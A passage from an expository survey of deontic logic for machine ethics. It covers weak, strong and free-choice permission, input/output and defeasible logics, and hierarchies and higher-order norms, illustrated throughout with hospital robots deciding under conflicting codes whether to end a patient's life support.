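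Adding ¬J, ¬J* and ¬O* to R1's premises does not help, because all three rows already assume them. The rule J → Ob₁ term gives R1 a duty if J is in force, but R1 might also have duties from other sources, such as the law or a doctor's order. To rule out such duties, a programmer could add two converse rules, Ob₁ term → J and Ob₁ ¬term → O*. Together with ¬J and ¬O*, these rules make both options permitted. But they also imply that nothing outside the four codes can oblige R1 to keep a patient alive, which would be false in any real hospital.

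A robot that performs only provably permitted acts therefore cannot act. Bringsjord and colleagues would have it suspend its activity and consult people. Suspension happens to be safe in this case because the life support keeps running. However, R1 has not proved that it may keep H1 on life support either, and if the life-support machine needed R1 to change its battery every few hours, suspending R1 would kill H1.

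Bringsjord and colleagues expect real codes to avoid such gaps by classifying every basic action of a hospital robot as permissible, obligatory or forbidden. This is demanding for a drafter because an action's status depends on the circumstances. Ten independent yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 situations to consider for each action.

### Weak and strong permission

An act is weakly permitted if no norm in the code forbids it, and strongly permitted if some norm expressly allows it. In an example from *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), a norm allows people either to have cats or not to have them, but no norm mentions bobcats, so having a cat is strongly permitted while having a bobcat is only weakly permitted. Standard deontic logic cannot express this difference because it counts an act as permitted whenever the act occurs in at least one acceptable world. The paper represents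 the difference using preferences: the code ranks having and not having a cat equally, but does not rank having a bobcat against not having one.

Under O, ending the life support and refraining from it are both weakly permitted, as with having a bobcat. This is consistent with the result that R1 cannot prove Pe₁ term. That formula means that R1 has no duty to refrain, whereas weak permission means only that no such duty follows from the code. A robot that acts on weak permissions would be free to end H1's life support.

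Showing that an act is weakly permitted can take work, because it means showing that nothing in the code forbids the act. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Logical Framework for Weak Permissions in Criminal Procedure*, point out that a judge determines this in a criminal trial, and they sketch a dialogue game for arguing about it. Similarly, if a robot's theorem prover runs out of time before finding a prohibition, the robot has not shown that the act is weakly permitted.

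### Three definitions in input/output logic

Makinson and van der Torre (2003) defined three kinds of permission for codes written as pairs. Let G be a set of obligations and P a set of express permissions, also written as pairs, and let (a, x) ∈ out(G) mean that G makes x obligatory given a. Suppose R2 has one norm of each kind:

- G contains (drug, log): if R2 gives the drug, it must log the dose.
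- P contains (pain, drug): if H2 is in pain, R2 may give the drug.

*Negative permission* is weak permission. Given a, x is negatively permitted if G does not forbid it:

(a, x) ∈ negperm(G) if and only if (a, ¬x) ∉ out(G).

For example, R2 may take the lift when H2 is in pain, because G does not imply an obligation not to take it. This definition is useful for checking acts the drafters never considered.

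*Static positive permission* covers what the code expressly allows and what follows from that together with the obligations:

Let G be a code's set of conditional obligations and P its set of explicit conditional permissions. The code statically permits x under condition a, written (a, x) ∈ statperm(P, G), if and only if (a, x) ∈ out(G ∪ Q) for some Q that is empty or contains one pair from P. Here, out(G ∪ Q) is the set of pairs derivable from G and Q together.

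If H2 is in pain, R2 may give the drug. With reusable output, R2 may also log the dose, because (pain, drug) and (drug, log) together yield (pain, log). This definition is useful for determining what the code actually grants.

*Dynamic positive permission* concerns what drafters could forbid without taking away a permission that the code already grants:

(a, x) ∈ dynperm(P, G) if and only if (c, ¬z) ∈ out(G ∪ {(a, ¬x)}) for some (c, z) ∈ statperm(P, G) with c consistent.

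Suppose the managers consider forbidding R2 to give the drug at night, (night, ¬drug). This ban would conflict with R2's static permission to give the drug on nights when H2 is in pain. So (night, drug) is dynamically but not statically permitted. The definition is meant for people who change codes, or for a higher code that limits what a lower one may require. R2 should not treat (night, drug) as permission to give the drug at night to a patient who is not in pain.

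Such a misreading is possible because negative and static permissions behave differently when conditions change. If R2 may give the drug whenever H2 is in pain, it also has a static permission to do so when H2 is in pain at night. Negative permission instead carries over from the specific case to the general one. If nothing forbids the drug when H2 is in pain at night, then nothing forbids it at night in general, since a general ban would have covered the specific case. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023), in *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, observe that dynamic permissions follow the same rules as negative ones in the original input/output logics. A robot should therefore test a negative permission against everything it knows about the situation.

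Static permission uses at most one express permission at a time because permission to do each of two things does not generally imply permission to do both. In the standard example, Alice may drink and may drive, but she may not drink and drive. Combining a permission with an obligation can cause the same problem. Olszewski and colleagues describe a citizen of both Luxembourg and Poland who must vote in European elections as a Luxembourger and may vote as a Pole, although nobody may vote twice. A logic that combines norms without restriction permits both votes. Input/output logics with a built-in consistency check avoid this.

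Weakening the output causes a different problem. Olszewski and colleagues adapt a medical example from Fred Feldman in which a patient may receive two medicines together, but one is dangerous without the other. If permissions extend to their logical consequences, permission to give both implies permission to give the dangerous one alone. For such cases, they recommend an input/output logic without weakening.

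### Permission as an exception

Express permissions often serve as exceptions to prohibitions. The ward rule forbids R2 to enter rooms at night, but the managers may want to let it enter when a nurse calls. If they write the exception as call ⇒ Ob enter and rank it above the ward rule, R2 must enter whenever a nurse calls. They need a rule that blocks the prohibition without creating a duty.

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways to write such a rule. A *defeater*, call ⇝ enter, can stop R2 from proving that entry is forbidden but never supports a conclusion of its own. A *permissive rule*, call ⇒ Pe enter, also blocks the prohibition and can establish that entry is permitted. That conclusion may trigger other rules, such as "if R2 may enter, it must disinfect its wheels first". Permissive rules for opposite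 acts do not conflict, so R2 can be permitted both to enter and to stay outside.

Proving Pe enter works like proving an obligation, except that R2 starts from a permissive rule and only rules that oblige it to stay outside can oppose it. The ranking matters here:

| Rule for when a nurse calls | Is entry still forbidden? | Can R2 prove Pe enter? |
|---|---|---|
| permissive rule, ranked above the ward rule | no | yes |
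| permissive rule, unranked | no | no |
| permissive rule, ranked below the ward rule | yes | no |

In the second row, the permissive rule is strong enough to block the prohibition but not to establish a permission. Entry is only weakly permitted, so a robot that needs proof of permission would stay in the corridor while the nurse calls. The managers may never notice the missing ranking if they check only that the prohibition is blocked.

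Governatori and colleagues find the same structure in Australia's consumer credit law of 2009, which bans everyone from engaging in credit activities without a licence. They represent the ban as a rule with no condition, and the effect of a licence as a permissive rule that overrides it. Reasoning still takes linear time with permissive rules added. The logic also has separate rules for refuting a conclusion, so a program can show that a prohibition does not follow. If it refutes Ob ¬x, then x is weakly permitted.

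Input/output logic can treat permissions as exceptions too. Olszewski and colleagues define an "obligation with exceptions" as one that follows from the code's obligations when no static permission allows the opposite. If parking is forbidden in general but permitted at weekends, the ban applies on Monday but not on Saturday. Using weak permission in this definition would create no exceptions, because an act is weakly permitted only if no prohibition on it follows from the code.

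In Makinson and van der Torre's original account, a permission that contradicts an obligation makes the whole code inconsistent. In *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation*, Audun Stolpe proposes to fix this by giving express permissions priority over obligations and removing as much from the obligations as is necessary to make room for them. This suits a hospital that uses permissions only to relax its rules, but it would be dangerous in one where a general permission to save money could override a duty to relieve pain.

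### Permission from a conflict

The drafters mistakenly left the pain rule and the exam rule unranked, so R2 can prove neither duty during an examination. In defeasible logic, giving the drug and withholding it are then both weakly permitted, and R2 is free to do either.

Governatori and Rotolo (2025), in *Deontic Argumentation*, discuss a real case of this kind. In 2019 the Italian government banned the Sea Watch 3, an NGO rescue ship, from rescuing migrants in waters near Italy. Maritime law requires a ship to assist a nearby vessel in distress. Their formalisation includes a further rule that if a ship is permitted not to assist, it must alert the authorities and keep clear. Suppose there is no agreed ranking between the ban and the duty to assist, and the ship alerts the authorities but stays. If the conflict creates a weak permission not to assist, and this is enough to trigger the further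 rule, the ship breaks that rule by staying. If the conflict creates no permission, the ship has no duty to leave.

Two standard methods for evaluating arguments yield no weak permission here. Grounded semantics accepts an argument only if arguments it has already accepted can defend it. The arguments for a duty to assist and a duty not to assist attack each other, so it accepts neither, which leaves the weak permissions undefended. Stable semantics produces two complete positions, one for each duty, and neither weak permission appears in both. Governatori and Rotolo propose a semantics that rejects an argument if an opposing argument has acceptable premises. This semantics rejects both duties and accepts both weak permissions.

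An Italian court later settled the ranking by holding that maritime law prevailed in this case, but a robot needs an answer before a court can rule. If the robot acts on weak permissions, its designers should probably make it distinguish an act that no rule forbids from an act that one rule forbids and another requires, because the second is a sign that the code should be corrected.

### Two ways to close a code

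A hospital can adopt a closing rule for acts that its code leaves out, either "all that is not forbidden is permitted" or "all that is not permitted is forbidden". Alchourrón and Bulygin pointed out that the first rule is ambiguous. If "permitted" means weakly permitted (not forbidden), the rule is true of every code by definition and closes no gaps. If it means strongly permitted (permitted by a norm in the code), the rule is false of any code with a gap, unless someone adopts it as an additional norm.

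Criminal law usually follows the first rule. Governatori and Rotolo cite an Italian provision that requires a judge to acquit when the law does not make the act a crime. For example, a public officer who signs a document without knowing that it is forged goes unpunished, because the prohibition covers only those who know. Logic programs that treat whatever they cannot prove as false follow the same rule if they define an act as permitted when they cannot prove it is prohibited. The rule lets people act without asking first, and it works tolerably well when they have other reasons not to do harm. R1 has no such reasons unless someone programs them in, and under O this rule lets it end H1's life support.

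The second rule is safer for R1, but applying it literally leads to a contradiction. O expressly permits neither ending the life support nor refraining from ending it, so the rule would forbid both. R1 would then have a duty to refrain and a duty not to refrain, which axiom D excludes. The rule works only if it applies to a chosen set of acts, such as interventions on a patient, and does not apply to refraining from them. Even then, under O, it would forbid R1 to reconnect a loose cable or silence a false alarm, as well as to end the life support.

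The Australian credit law applies the second rule to one kind of activity, through an explicit ban with exceptions. Bringsjord and colleagues apply a version of it to everything a robot does. Their version avoids the contradiction because it requires the robot not to perform an act without a proof, but does not classify that act as forbidden. Standard deontic logic has no closing rule, so R1's status under O is unsettled.

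In defeasible deontic logic, a closing rule can be an ordinary rule with no condition and the lowest priority. A hospital could therefore forbid by default any act that might injure a patient and permit all other acts by default, and every specific norm would override these defaults. For R1, the single rule ⇒ Ob₁ ¬term would fill the gap in O. The managers would still have to decide which acts might injure a patient, but this is easier than classifying every act in every situation.

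### "You may have tea or coffee"

A host who says "you may have tea or coffee" normally means that the guest may choose either one. Logicians call this free-choice permission and write it as the inference from Pe(p ∨ q) to Pe p ∧ Pe q.

The inference is invalid in standard deontic logic. Pe(p ∨ q) is true if p or q holds in some acceptable world. Tea might hold in one such world while coffee holds in none. Suppose the managers write that R2 may give the drug by mouth or by drip. R2 can conclude that at least one method is permitted, but it cannot prove which. A robot limited to provably permitted acts would use neither method, although the managers thought they had allowed both.

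Adding free choice as an axiom is worse. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, set out how it makes everything permitted as soon as anything is. Suppose R1 may call a nurse:

1. If R1 calls a nurse, then R1 calls a nurse or ends the life support.
2. Permission extends to logical consequences, so R1 may "call a nurse or end the life support".
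3. By free choice, R1 may end the life support.

They block step 2 for strong permission because expressly permitting one act should not expressly permit an alternative nobody mentioned. They also reject unrestricted free choice because a person can be allowed to choose between two acts without being allowed to do both at once. At a formal dinner, one may eat or talk, but not talk while eating. With unrestricted free choice, talking would be both permitted and forbidden as soon as a guest began to eat.

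Their replacement has two axioms, where Peₛ is strong permission:

- Peₛ(p ∨ q) ∧ Ob ¬p → Peₛ q
- Peₛ(p ∨ q) ∧ ¬Ob ¬p ∧ ¬Ob ¬q → Peₛ p ∧ Peₛ q

The first removes forbidden options, and the second permits those that remain. If a doctor forbids giving the drug by mouth, R2 can derive an express permission to use the drip. If no doctor has intervened, R2 must first prove that neither method is forbidden, so it needs a closing rule here as well.

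A closing rule combined with the second axiom can produce an unwanted permission. Governatori and Rotolo allow logically equivalent statements to replace each other inside a permission, and "R1 calls a nurse" is equivalent to "R1 calls a nurse and ends the life support, or calls a nurse and does not end it". If the closing rule makes both options count as not forbidden, the axiom turns a permission to call a nurse into an express permission to call a nurse and end the life support. In standard deontic logic, an explicit ban on ending the life support would prevent this, because the ban also covers ending it while calling a nurse.

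Another approach takes "p is permitted" to mean that every way of doing p is acceptable. This makes free choice valid, but permission to call a nurse would again cover calling one while ending the life support. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) describes this kind of permission as harder to handle than weak permission because it passes from a statement to more specific ones, the reverse of the usual direction.

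The puzzle has no agreed account. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) lists free choice among inferences that are formally invalid but intuitively acceptable, and *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes it, along with Ross's paradox, in a test of how language models reason about norms. Anyone who scores such a test has to decide whether to count the logic's answer or an ordinary guest's answer as correct.

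Even the ordinary reading can mislead a robot that checks one act at a time. R2 might find that giving the drug by mouth is permitted and do so, then find that the drip is permitted too, and give H2 a double dose. Governatori and Rotolo leave this problem to logics that track how often an agent has used a permission. A hospital can avoid the double dose by writing a separate permission for each method into the code and adding that once R2 has used one, it must not use the other for the same dose.

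## What may an agent do when one code contains, outranks or governs another?

A hospital robot seldom works under a single code. The ward has its own rules, the hospital has rules for all its wards, and the law applies to everyone. To work out what it may do, the robot needs to know how these codes are related. Three relations matter, and a drafter can easily mistake one for another:

- *Containment*: whenever the larger code is in force, so is the smaller one. O* contains O in this sense.
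- *Ranking*: the higher code prevails if the two conflict.
- *Governing*: the higher code has norms about which norms the lower code may impose.

A hospital code can outrank a ward code without containing any of its rules, and can govern it without having any rules about what robots should do.

### Containment

The conditional O* → O carries every duty in O over to O*. If the codes consist only of duties and prohibitions, and the logic has no exceptions, extra norms never cancel a duty. A robot under the larger code therefore has at least as many duties as before and at most as many weak permissions. For example, R1 is weakly permitted to end H1's life support under O because no norm forbids it, but R1 loses that permission under O*, which contains a norm forbidding it.

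The number of provable permissions can grow at the same time. Under O, R1 could not prove that it may keep H1 on life support, but its duty under O* lets it prove this. A robot that acts on weak permissions therefore loses an option under the larger code, while a robot that acts only on permissions it can prove gains one.

If a larger code adds exceptions to a smaller code it contains, a robot that complies with the larger code may break the smaller one. For example, a new permission for R2 to enter rooms at night when a nurse calls cancels part of a prohibition in the smaller code. In a hospital that uses defeasible rules, the longest code may therefore not be the strictest.

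### Codes that exclude each other

In the logic of the hospital example, J and O* cannot both be in force. The proof is short:

1. J → Ob₁ term, from code J.
2. Ob₁ term → ¬Ob₁ ¬term, from axiom D.
3. O* → Ob₁ ¬term, from code O*.
4. J → ¬O*, from steps 1 to 3.

If J is in force, the first two steps rule out a duty to keep H1 on life support. O* would create that duty, so O* is not in force. Applying the same argument to R2 and the medication shows that J* excludes both O and O*. J and O are compatible because they concern different robots, although together they lead to the outcome graded very bad.

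This proof is useful for checking a draft, but its conclusion can be false of actual hospitals because authorities do issue incompatible norms, as Alchourrón and Bulygin argued against axiom D. A transplant department might adopt J on Monday and the intensive care unit might adopt O* on Tuesday. A robot that knew only about Monday's decision would infer that Tuesday's never took effect. If its records contained both decisions, its premises would be contradictory and it could prove anything.

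One can instead treat the conflict as a defect in the norms, while accepting that both codes exist. *Normative Inconsistency* (Payette, 2018) describes two ways to do this. The first comes from von Wright, who held that a rational lawmaker intends people to be able to follow the norms. He called a set of norms consistent if each permitted act is logically compatible with all the obligations taken together. A set fails this test if two duties conflict, or if it requires an act and also permits omitting it. A set of permissions alone always passes, since nobody has to use a permission.

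Von Wright's test requires more than being able to avoid breaking either code. Suppose the hospital permits robots to pause at any time, and the ward requires R1 to stay active all night. R1 can comply with both codes by staying active, but the test counts them as inconsistent because R1 can never use the permission.

The second approach comes from Charles Hamblin, who pictured an agent's possible futures as a branching tree and a code as the set of illegal steps. A *quandary* is a position from which every available step is illegal. R1 starts in one when J and O* are both in force. Other combinations create quandaries that an agent can avoid. Suppose one code requires R2 to deliver a drug within ten minutes of accepting a request, and another forbids it to carry drugs for two patients at once. R2 may get into a quandary if it accepts two requests together, but can avoid this by accepting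 them one at a time. Payette reports that Hamblin distinguished codes under which no agent can reach a quandary from codes under which an agent must choose a particular course to avoid one.

### Status relative to a code

The contradiction between J and O* disappears if we label each duty with its code. Ob₁[J] p means "according to J, R1 ought to see to it that p", so Ob₁[J] term and Ob₁[O*] ¬term can both be true. Axiom D still prevents J from imposing two contradictory duties on R1, but no axiom connects duties under J with duties under O*.

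*Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II* (Goble 2004) gives a semantics for such labels. Each normative standard has its own ranking of possible worlds, so there can be one "ought" for federal law and another for the rules of a game. An act is obligatory under a standard if it occurs in some world and in every world ranked at least as high as that one. Each labelled operator obeys standard deontic logic if its ranking is transitive and any two worlds are comparable in it.

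With labels, the four codes give these verdicts:

| Code | R1 ends H1's life support | R1 keeps H1 on life support | R2 delays H2's medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | obligatory | forbidden | weakly permitted |
| O | weakly permitted | weakly permitted | forbidden |
| J* | obligatory | forbidden | obligatory |
| O* | forbidden | obligatory | forbidden |

J thus forbids keeping H1 on life support and O permits it, and a robot can store both facts. It can also store what J requires while J is only a draft, because the term Ob₁[J] concerns only the content of J, not whether J is in force. However, R1 cannot yet work out what to do from a list of labelled verdicts alone.

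### All codes, some code, or the highest

Goble defines two senses of "ought" for summarising what several standards require. The *indefinite* sense, written here as Ob∃ p, means that at least one standard requires p. The *core* sense, written Ob∀ p, means that every standard does.

If every standard can compare any two worlds, the core sense obeys all of standard deontic logic. The principle Ob∀ p → ¬Ob∃ ¬p also links it to the indefinite sense, and means that no standard forbids what all of them require. The indefinite sense follows a weaker logic that allows conflicting obligations. With J and O* in force, Ob∃ term and Ob∃ ¬term are both true for R1, but they don't produce a contradiction because the logic does not combine them into an obligation to do both.

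That tolerance prevents R2 from deriving some duties that follow only from the two codes together. Suppose the hospital code requires R2 to give a drug by mouth or by drip, and the ward code forbids giving it by mouth. R2 can satisfy both codes only by using the drip. But neither code alone requires the drip, and the indefinite sense does not let R2 combine them, so R2 cannot derive a duty to use it.

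For deciding what R1 may do, each way of combining J and O* gives a different result:

| Rule for combining J and O* | May R1 end the life support? | May R1 keep H1 on it? |
|---|---|---|
| an act needs permission from every code | no | no |
| permission from one code is enough | yes | yes |
| the higher code decides, with O* above J | no | yes |
| the higher code decides, with J above O* | yes | no |

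The first rule gives R1 no clear instructions. The second is worse because it permits R1 to treat H1 in any way. Only ranking the codes gives R1 definite instructions, and these are humane only if O* ranks higher.

Goble adds a ranking of the standards and uses it to compare obligations. One act is at least as obligatory as another if, for every standard that requires the second act, some standard ranked at least as high requires the first. When O* outranks J, keeping H1 on life support is at least as obligatory as ending it, but not vice versa. When neither code ranks above the other, neither comparison holds and the conflict remains unresolved.

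"The higher code decides" also needs care where the higher code has no rule. Suppose O outranks J and both are in force. O contains nothing about R1, so it weakly permits R1 to keep H1 on life support. If weak permissions in a higher code could override duties in a lower one, lower codes could never add duties on matters the higher code left out, and would have little point. But if only the norms in O can override J, then J applies and R1 must end the life support. Placing a humane code at the top therefore protects H1 only if that code has a norm about R1.

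### Hierarchies of regulations

Lawyers have long ranked regulations, and the formal study of such rankings goes back to *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (Alchourrón and Makinson, 1981). The paper treats a code as a set of statements with a partial ordering, so some pairs of regulations may be unranked. It uses the ordering to resolve contradictions in a code and to settle what remains after a repeal.

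Repeal needs an ordering of regulations because a duty can depend on several of them together. Suppose a hospital norm requires R2 to answer every call, and a ward norm requires it to answer calls in the patient's room. Together they oblige R2 to enter rooms at night. Someone could repeal "the duty to enter rooms at night" by deleting either norm. An ordering that ranks hospital norms above ward norms settles the choice by deleting the ward norm. Alchourrón and Makinson show that, for finite contradictory codes, repealing something and then selecting among the codes that could remain is exactly as powerful as their separate procedure for drawing conclusions from a contradictory code.

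A judge who chooses between remainders has to compare whole sets of norms. *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) gives one way to extend a ranking from norms to sets. A set C is at least as good as a set B if, for every norm only in B, some norm only in C ranks at least as high. Under this rule, a set that keeps one hospital norm beats a set that instead keeps any number of lower ward norms.

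Liao and colleagues point out that some conflicts can remain even in a hierarchy. In the puzzle of Corporal O'Reilly, applying three procedures to the same complete ranking of three orders gave three different answers. Developers who rank layers of instructions for language models face similar choices.

### Permissions from a higher authority

An express permission in a higher-ranking code can block a prohibition in a lower-ranking one, a use that permissions lack within a single code. In a game that David Lewis described in 1979, a master commands a slave, and whatever the master has not forbidden is permitted. The master therefore needs to issue a permission only to withdraw an earlier command. In 1986 Eugenio Bulygin added a third player. The master, Rex, appoints a Minister whose commands are as binding as Rex's, except that the Minister cannot change what Rex has decided. If Rex permits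 hunting on Saturdays and the Minister then bans hunting all week, hunting is still permitted on Saturdays.

Nobody had forbidden hunting when Rex permitted it, so the permission cancelled no prohibition. It was meant to limit what the Minister could do later. Hansen and van der Torre call such a norm weakly but not strongly redundant, because removing it would change nothing now but would make a difference once a lower authority added a conflicting norm.

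In 2003 Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre built this idea into input/output logic. Suppose the hospital board has permitted R2 to enter a room when a nurse calls, (call, enter), and a ward manager then forbids entry at night, (night, ¬enter). R2 determines the status of entry by constrained output with ranked norms, except that the maximal sets now contain permissions as well as obligations. To test whether a set is consistent, R2 adds the set's permissions to its obligations one at a time.

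On a night without a call, the ban and the permission are consistent because the permission's condition is false, so R2 keeps both norms and the ban applies. When a nurse calls at night, the two norms conflict, so there are two maximal consistent sets, one with the ban and one with the permission. The board outranks the manager, so R2 keeps the permission and may enter.

The manager has done nothing wrong in this case. The ban remains part of the ward's code but is overridden whenever a nurse calls. The board might instead want to forbid managers from issuing certain rules, which requires norms about norms.

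### Tiers of institutions

King, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions*, give a full account of how one set of norms can govern another. By an institution they mean a set of rules that regulates some system, such as a contract or a statute. The institutions form tiers. Tier 0 consists of the agents and their actions, tier 1 imposes norms on the agents, tier 2 imposes norms on tier 1, and further tiers continue in the same way. Every norm has one of two forms:

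- obl(a, d): a must come about before the deadline d. The norm is fulfilled if a comes strictly before d, and violated if d comes first.
- pro(a, d): a must not come about before the deadline d. The norm is fulfilled if d comes first, and violated if a comes before d or at the same moment.

The aim a and the deadline d can be events, conditions or other norms. If either is a norm, the whole is a higher-order norm. For example, obl(x, y) is a duty to do x before y, and pro(obl(x, y), z) forbids anyone from imposing that duty before z. In obl(w, obl(x, y)), the deadline is a norm, so w must happen before anyone imposes the duty.

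Each institution has a current state, which lists the facts and norms that hold. Its rules specify which norms an event adds or removes, and everything else carries over to the next state. A norm is removed once it is fulfilled or violated. The model's built-in closing rule permits anything that is not prohibited.

To monitor compliance, a program runs the tier 1 institution on a sequence of events and passes the resulting norms and violations up to tier 2. The tier 2 institution responds to the same events with its own norms. If tier 1 imposes a duty that tier 2 currently prohibits, the program records a violation by tier 1.

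### The worker on a sensitive street

King and colleagues apply this to a worker who photographs storm damage on request. The worker's contract with a client is the tier 1 institution. It has two main rules:

- If the client requests a photo, the worker must provide it before leaving the current location.
- If the client requests the worker's location, the worker must reveal it before leaving that location.

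The worker also has a service policy, which is the tier 2 institution and governs any contract that a client offers. It has a rule about each of these duties:

- After a photo request, the worker must accept the request before the contract imposes a duty to provide the photo.
- While the worker is in a sensitive location, the contract must not impose a duty to reveal it.

King and colleagues test a sequence in which the client requests a photo while the worker is on street A. The worker walks to street B, which is sensitive, without accepting the request or taking the photo. The client then asks where the worker is.

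| Event | Worker's status under the contract | Contract's status under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| photo request on street A | must provide a photo before leaving street A | must not impose this duty before the worker accepts, but already has |
| worker moves to street B | has violated the duty to provide a photo | has violated the policy on photos; must not now require the worker to reveal the location |
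| location request on street B | must reveal the location before leaving street B | violates the policy on locations |

After the last event, the contract obliges the worker to reveal the location. The policy assigns no status to that act, because its norms are addressed to the contract. It does not permit the worker to keep the location private, and a worker who leaves street B without revealing it breaks the contract. The program's final state no longer contains the violated prohibition but still contains the duty to reveal the location.

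The same gap exists in standard deontic logic. "It is forbidden that p be obligatory" is Fo Ob p, or Ob ¬Ob p. Since no axiom leads from Ob q to q, this does not imply ¬Ob p, so a wrongly imposed duty can still exist. In the agency logic of the hospital example, however, Ob₁ ¬Ob₁ term does imply ¬Ob₁ term if the models make R1's duties the same in every world at the moment of choice. If R1 lacks the duty in the ideal worlds, it also lacks it in the actual one, so in such models the logic cannot represent a code that imposes a duty in breach of a higher norm.

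The policy protects the worker before the contract begins. The worker's side can check the contract for violations in one sequence of events, or in all sequences up to a chosen length, and reject it if the program finds any. King and colleagues also feed the violations into a learning program that looks for the smallest changes that would make the contract comply. It suggests, among other changes, imposing the photo duty only when the worker accepts the request, and the location duty only when the location is not sensitive. The example assumes that a trusted third party can confirm that a location is sensitive without revealing it.

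King and colleagues want higher-order norms to be breakable because this leaves room for local decisions. The drafter of a lower code may delete an offending norm, replace it with a permitted one that serves the same goal, or keep it and accept the consequence, which for a contract is rejection. They acknowledge that their check can miss breaches in public law, because it detects a breach only when an event triggers an offending rule. A national law as a whole can breach an EU directive before anyone applies the law.

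If a hospital board forbids wards to oblige R1 to end life support and a ward adopts J anyway, the ward breaches the board's code, but R1 still has the duty that J imposes. The hospital could therefore be badly mistaken if it relied on this prohibition to protect H1. To protect H1, the board could add its own ban on ending life support and rank it above J, or it could prevent ward norms of this kind from taking effect.

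### Breach and invalidity

A norm that breaches a higher code exists and binds its subjects until someone changes it. A void norm never comes into existence. R1's situation is different in each case:

| | J's norm breaches the board's code | J's norm is void |
|---|---|---|
| Does R1 have a duty to end the life support? | yes, under J | no |
| What has the ward done? | imposed a norm that it should not have | tried and failed to impose a norm |
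| What if R1 keeps H1 on life support? | R1 violates J | R1 violates nothing |

King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, describes lawmakers as weakly constrained in how they design rules and strongly constrained in how and when they enact them. A government can pass a law that infringes a human rights charter, though it may be punished for doing so, but it cannot pass a law without following its own legislative procedure.

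King, Dignum and Jonker model the strong tie in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* with rules of the form "A counts as B in context C", such as "a majority vote counts as changing the law if the voters form the government". If the conditions hold, the change occurs; otherwise, the institution continues under its existing rules. The conditions can refer to the change's effects. For example, one rule lets a government change the law only if the change would not retroactively make anyone a criminal. To test this, the model compares the institution's history under the old rules with its history under the proposed ones.

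Retroactive changes can also undo earlier changes. In another example, a monarch enacts a law that all fences must be white, and parliament then retroactively repeals the monarch's power to make laws, starting from a date before the fence law. The fence law disappears too, because the monarch had no power to enact it under the revised history. A change could in principle remove the rule that made it possible. The model avoids this paradox by leaving out changes that would undermine themselves and applying as many of the others as it can.

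Anyone who formalises a code has to find out which consequence the real institution attaches to a defect. King, Dignum and Jonker give a retroactive British tax law of 2008 as an example of an impossible change, citing the European Convention on Human Rights. But British courts can only declare an act of parliament incompatible with the convention. The act stays in force, so in Britain such a law would be a breach rather than an impossible change.

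Some norms are binding at first but later stop being so. *Automated multi-level governance compliance checking*, by King, De Vos and colleagues, mentions both fines and annulment as penalties for non-compliant legislation. A law still binds citizens after their government is fined for it, but not after the law is annulled. A robot would therefore need to know whether a court has annulled a norm, and from what date.

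A norm can also be invalid because its issuer lacks competence, which is the range of matters an authority may regulate. Hansen and van der Torre represent each authority's competence as a set of statements, and a system respects competence if every norm's content belongs to its issuer's set. If a ward manager has competence over how robots move but not over treatment, a program can reject a norm the manager issues about life support without comparing it with any higher norm. This test is simple enough to run each time someone adds a norm to R1's code.

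### Rules about rules

The two kinds of defect call for different formal tools. Defeasible deontic logic began without either, since Governatori and colleagues excluded nested norms such as "it is obligatory that it be permitted". In *Governing Governance*, King knew of no defeasible logic that handled norms governing other norms. Later versions add meta-rules, which are rules whose conclusions are themselves rules. A hospital could write:

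ward adopts J, board approves J ⇒ (H1 is stable ⇒ Ob₁ term)

R1 can use the inner rule only if it first proves that the rule exists. If the board has not approved J, R1 cannot prove this and has no duty to end the life support. Meta-rules therefore suit questions of validity, and they can have exceptions and priorities like other defeasible rules. A designer must also decide when two meta-rules conflict. They clearly conflict if one adds a rule and the other removes it. It is less clear whether they conflict if they add two rules with opposite conclusions, because those rules may never apply in the same situation.

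The lightweight logic of Engesser and Ciabattoni suits questions about whether a norm has been violated. Their example of a higher-order norm is Obₑ(Fo smoking | Fo drinking), which means that where drinking is forbidden, smoking ought to be forbidden too. This norm is violated if drinking is forbidden and smoking is not. An agent that lights a cigarette does not violate it, because the norm implies only that there ought to be a ban on smoking, not that there is one.

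The board's norm about J has the form Foₑ(Ob term | B), where B means that the board's code is in force. J contains Obₑ(term | J). If both codes are in force, then Ob term and Fo Ob term are both true. The logic allows this, and a program can report the breach of the board's norm.

Engesser and Ciabattoni's agents choose the act with the lowest total weight of violated norms, and here the breach turns out to be irrelevant to R1's choice. Suppose the board's norm has weight 5 and J's has weight 1:

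| R1's choice | Violation of the board's norm | Violation of J's norm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| end the life support | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| keep H1 on life support | 5 | 1 | 6 |

R1 ends the life support. Raising the weight of the board's norm would not change this, because R1 cannot affect whether J imposes the duty. The weight does matter to the person who writes the ward's code, because Engesser and Ciabattoni's framework can treat the norms themselves as things to decide on, and a drafter who leaves out J's norm avoids the violation. To influence R1, the board needs a norm about R1's own act. Adding Foₑ(term | B) with weight 2 raises the total weight against ending the life support to 7, and R1 then keeps H1 alive.

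Weights differ from ranks in that several lower weights can add up to more than a higher one. Three ward norms of weight 1 outweigh a hospital norm of weight 2, whereas in Hansen and van der Torre's comparison of sets, one hospital norm took priority over any number of ward norms. To get a strict ranking, a drafter has to give each norm a weight greater than the sum of all lower weights.

A robot can also use the weights when it is unsure which codes are in force. Engesser and Ciabattoni have the agent judge each action by its worst case among the situations it considers possible. They argue that assuming the best case is unrealistic and that averaging would need probabilities the agent may not have. Suppose R1 believes that J is in force but does not know whether the hospital has adopted O*, and that violating J has weight 1 and violating O* has weight 2. Keeping H1 on life support violates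 J, so its weight is 1 in either case. Ending life support violates nothing if O* is not in force, but violates O* if it is, so its worst case is 2. R1 therefore keeps H1 on life support. If the weights were reversed, R1 would end it.

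## Which machines have reasoned from such codes, and how well?

The hospital robots of 2006 existed only as formulas in a theorem prover, which took the facts about the ward as given. A working robot gets its facts from cameras and records, and its software has to turn a verdict such as "forbidden" into a choice of movement. Some programs discard forbidden plans just before the robot moves. Others use the verdicts during training, so the robot learns to avoid violations before it starts work.

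### Robot laws inside a planner

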